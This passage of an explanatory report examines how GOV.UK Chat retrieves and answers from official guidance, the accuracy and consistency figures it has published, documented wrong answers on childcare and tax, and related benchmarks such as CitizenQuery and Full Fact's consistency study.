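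Opening the sources helped participants when the model was wrong. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the benefit may reflect differences between people who check sources and people who don't. The sources in that experiment also usually contained the right information. A parent who follows a link to the opening page of the Tax-Free Childcare guide, which omits the income limit, may become more confident in a wrong answer.

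The same experiment found that inconsistencies in a model's explanation can make people less likely to rely on a wrong answer. This supports the earlier concern about systems that are consistently wrong.

Even people who check citations may not react to a bad one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), some participants received citations chosen at random. Those who opened one did not trust the chatbot less on later questions. An agency therefore can't count on its users to notice and report bad citations.

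Better presentation of sources could help. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that shows supporting and contradicting excerpts next to the answer, so readers don't have to search through each source. In a laboratory study, readers understood the sources more deeply with this interface than with ordinary citations and a tool for asking questions about the documents. For a childcare question, the interface could show the entitlement and the £100,000 limit side by side. To do that reliably, it would have to draw excerpts from the whole guide, because the passages used for a wrong answer may not include the limit.

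## What is known about government assistants that answer from official guidance?

GOV.UK Chat links its answers to the guidance behind them and reminds users to check it. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built the assistant and runs GOV.UK, has published a good deal about how the assistant searches and how accurate GDS's assessors found it. But none of GDS's posts on the pilots, design or launch includes a figure for how often people get the same answer when they repeat or reword a question.

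### How GOV.UK Chat searches

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but the Government Digital Service (GDS) excludes from GOV.UK Chat the types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that don't suit a chatbot. An official record of the tool, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2025), estimates that about 100,000 pages remain, split into roughly 700,000 passages. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) put the number of pages at 80,000 when the tool launched in May 2026.

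The software cuts each page at its headings, according to *Message Queue consumption*, a guide for GDS's developers. The eligibility page for Tax-Free Childcare gives the minimum earnings under "Your income" but the £100,000 limit elsewhere, so this method probably puts them in different passages. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the generator receives each passage with the headings above it and a description of its page, so it can identify the scheme even if the passage doesn't name it. The headings help the search only if the software includes them in the embedding.

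GDS uses Amazon's Titan model for its embeddings. The decision record *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) shows that it was still using an OpenAI model in March 2025. It had switched by October. Judging by Wang and Tallent's comparison of embedding models, the switch probably changed which passages were retrieved for many questions.

GDS then adjusts the ranking with weights based on a review of every type of document on GOV.UK. This should help a current guide outrank an old press release, however someone words the question. But if the weights depend only on the document, they can't change the order of two passages from the same page. In the pay-rise example, all five passages come from the Tax-Free Childcare guide, so the passage on the income limit would probably stay in fourth place and be left out.

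According to GDS, searching by meaning handles different phrasings well, "though some edge cases remain". The post gives no figures for this. It also mentions experiments with hybrid search and cross-encoder reranking but doesn't give the results.

GDS rules out fixes aimed at particular questions because the assistant covers too many subjects for that to work at scale. This is a reasonable objection to keeping a list of standard questions for the whole of GOV.UK, but a weaker one to a glossary, since one entry linking "pay rise" to "adjusted net income" could improve many searches.

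### A corpus that changes all day

Whenever GOV.UK publishes a change, its publishing system sends a message to GOV.UK Chat, which replaces the changed passages in the text it searches and deletes those from withdrawn pages. The assistant may therefore search different text for two people who ask the same question on the same day.

Updates can also fail. If the software meets an error its developers did not anticipate, it discards the message and does not try again. *Message Queue consumption* explains that a developer would probably have to fix the code first. Until someone fixes it and resends the page, the index could still contain an old income limit or a withdrawn page. The guide doesn't show how often this happens.

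GDS keeps frozen copies of the index for testing. The documentation for these copies, *govuk-chat-opensearch*, describes how staff can restore several dated versions and put the same question to each. GDS therefore already has much of what it would need for a pinned corpus, but the public uses the live index.

### When it asks, answers or declines

The assistant first uses a language model to choose how to respond to each message, which it can treat as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer. It can ask for clarification if a question is ambiguous. GDS added this feature after its first pilot, in which the assistant couldn't confidently answer some people's questions because of how they were worded, and some of them got no answer.

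When the assistant does search, the generator has instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance and to cite its sources. These citations can link to a specific part of a page. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, the assistant gives a partial answer. A language model then checks the draft answer for problems such as advice or unsuitable language, and can block the draft.

These steps make answers vary regardless of which passages the search finds. The first model may classify one wording of a question as a request for information and another as a request for advice, so one person gets an answer and the other a refusal. Jang and colleagues found a similar problem in systems that let a model decide whether to search.

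### What does 90% accuracy mean?

GDS ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest.

An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. This test of accuracy is stricter about completeness than the one Magesh and colleagues used for legal research tools.

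Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers for GDS. In the second pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope. That sample is large enough for a fairly precise average, but GDS has not released its test questions and model answers, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment. The post also gives only one accuracy figure for all topics, so accuracy could be well above 90% on how to renew a passport and well below it on income limits.

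It is also unclear which changes raised accuracy to 90%. GDS credits its data scientists and advances in the underlying models, and it was changing the search, the instructions and the generator over the same period. The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answered, about 79% of all in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

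In a survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to come from 45 responses, and people may be satisfied with a wrong answer if it is convincing.

GDS lists "reliability – consistent performance and answers" among its six criteria for the assistant, so it may well have measured consistency. Consistency can't be calculated from the accuracy figure alone. By the formula given for the legal research tools, an error rate of 10% means that between 0% and 18% of questions could get one right and one wrong answer when asked twice. Rewording a question could produce more disagreement than repeating it, because rewording also changes the search.

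GDS made the assistant available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reported that the assistant was performing at the same level as in the recent pilot. If it answered 88% of those questions and a tenth of its answers were inaccurate or incomplete, it gave about 1,300 such answers. The number would be lower if many of the questions were outside its scope.

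### "The scheme does not have an upper income limit"

GDS's launch post lists childcare support among the subjects on which the assistant had been particularly helpful in testing. Dan Neidle, a tax expert and founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked it whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare. The assistant replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". The Times published his examples, and LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* repeated them.

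The explanation was false, but the "yes" was correct if Neidle's example involved no other income. The rise takes his pay to exactly £100,000, and the rule excludes only parents with an adjusted net income above that. An assessor who checked only the "yes" would have passed the answer. A parent who believed the explanation could accept another £1,000 and lose the support.

Neidle also asked whether he would have to declare the sale of two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300 and pay tax on it. The assistant replied that this depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax, without saying whether it was. Neidle called this "stupid", because that tax doesn't apply to a MacBook.

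Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, told The Times that the assistant had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was "much more accurate than the human context". LBC doesn't present these remarks as a reply to Neidle's examples, and its article includes no accuracy figure for call-centre staff to support the comparison. The government also stressed that the assistant gives information about services, not guidance. Neidle argued that it "gives the impression it provides advice", and telling someone they will still be eligible does sound like advice on their case.

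In early December 2026, GDS's launch post still carried no correction and no newer performance figures.

### The test by Which?

A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The assistant at first refused with messages such as "I cannot give advice". On her third attempt, it said its response had not met its content guidelines, possibly because it was unclear or misleading. She reworded the question and still got no answer.

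The third message suggests that the assistant wrote an answer and then blocked it, whereas the earlier refusals may have come before any search. Retrieval may have played no part in this difference.

The writer also asked about tax on rent. The assistant correctly explained the £1,000 allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline, but omitted that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It also omitted Making Tax Digital, reporting rules that had applied since April 2026 to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When she asked about those rules directly, it gave a detailed answer with thresholds and dates.

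The two questions were not equivalent, so different answers were appropriate. But the second answer shows that the assistant could find the Making Tax Digital rules when the user mentioned them by name, which a landlord who has never heard of them wouldn't know to do.

According to Which?, people who act on a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and may face a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its own wrong advice only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Which? considers a claim on this basis unlikely to succeed here, because the app contains repeated reminders to check the official guidance.

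### Did the search fail, or the generator?

Nobody can tell from Neidle's answer alone why the assistant denied that there was a limit. The search may have missed the passage that states the limit, and the generator may have treated its absence as evidence that no limit exists. The search may instead have found a passage about a different childcare scheme, or the generator may have received the right passage and failed to use it.

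If a link below the answer pointed to the part of the eligibility page with the £100,000 limit, the search had probably found that passage and passed it to the generator. The lack of such a link proves little, because the generator may have received the passage without citing it. LBC's article does not list the links that Neidle saw.

Staff with access to the logs could work through the possibilities in order.

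| Record | What it shows | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the index from that day | The current income limit is missing | The index update |
| Passages sent to the generator | The limit is in the index but not among these passages | The search |
| Passages sent to the generator | The limit is among them | The generator |

For a refusal, they would also need the decisions of the model that sorts the questions and the one that checks the drafts.

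GDS stores questions, answers and details of the language model's responses for 12 months. Those details should be enough to trace how an answer was produced if they include everything the generator received. *govuk-chat*, the application's documentation, defines a source as a passage used to support an answer, so a list of cited sources would not be enough because it could omit passages the generator received but ignored. If the full list is missing, staff could restore an earlier copy of the index and rerun the search, provided they still have the embedding model and ranking weights used when the question was asked.

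*govuk-chat-evaluation* also describes GDS software that tests each component separately, so GDS could publish separate figures for how often the search finds the provision that applies and how often the generator uses it correctly.

Users can see their own conversations for only 90 days. A parent who asked in May and discovered the income limit the following January could no longer look up the answer in the app, although GDS would still have it.

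### How well do models answer without retrieval?

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tested 11 language models on questions about British government services. None of the models had retrieval, so they answered from their training. The researchers plan to add tests with search. Their collection, CitizenQuery-UK, contains 22,066 questions with expected answers. A language model wrote the questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, phrasing the questions like those on forums such as Reddit.

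The researchers used 7,355 of the questions for seven of the models and a sample of 500 for the four ChatGPT models. Software split each answer into separate claims, and another language model checked them against the expected answer. The score combines two measures:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the expected answer (at most 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

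When the models received no example answers, their average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These scores can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, which is the share of answers that met the full standard. Suppose the expected answer to a childcare question contains eight facts, including the income limit. If a model makes eight claims and gets all of them right except for saying there is no limit, its precision and recall are both 7/8 and it scores 0.875. That is slightly above the best model's average, even though the error could cost a parent the top-up.

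The scores may also be too generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained an average of 16.6 more claims than the expected answers. For Haiku to average 0.87, the checker must have counted at least 77% of Haiku's claims as supported. If an expected answer had ten facts, the checker would have accepted about 20 claims as supported by those ten. The researchers report that the scores agreed well with human judgement on 100 outputs, but the checker was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 tested.

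The expected answers rely on a language model having summarised GOV.UK correctly. One example the researchers gave the model stated that the government tops up Tax-Free Childcare payments by 20%. The real top-up is £2 for every £8 the parent pays, or 25%.

The models declined fewer than 2% of the questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat left 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. Part of that difference is deliberate, because GDS prefers a partial answer or none to a misleading one. GDS also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular consumer assistants on government questions, but its post doesn't give their scores. Majithia and colleagues did not test GOV.UK Chat.

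The Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, refers to the "high levels of inconsistency seen in current systems". In this study, "inconsistency" means that scores varied widely from one question to another. The researchers did not reword the questions or report repeated attempts under the same conditions. A model that gave the same answer to every wording of a question could still have produced this spread of scores, so the study is not evidence about retrieval variance.

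### Other assistants

Portugal has a similar assistant on its gov.pt portal, which opened to the public in January 2025. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes it as a RAG system that searches the portal's own pages. These pages cover more than 2,300 public services, including passports and pensions, so the system has to find the right service for each question.

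For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading general-purpose chatbots every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of the questions. It defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when people ask in different ways. Most results were better than the title suggests, but Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases. Several models also presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied throughout the country. A model that repeated this error every day would still count as consistent.
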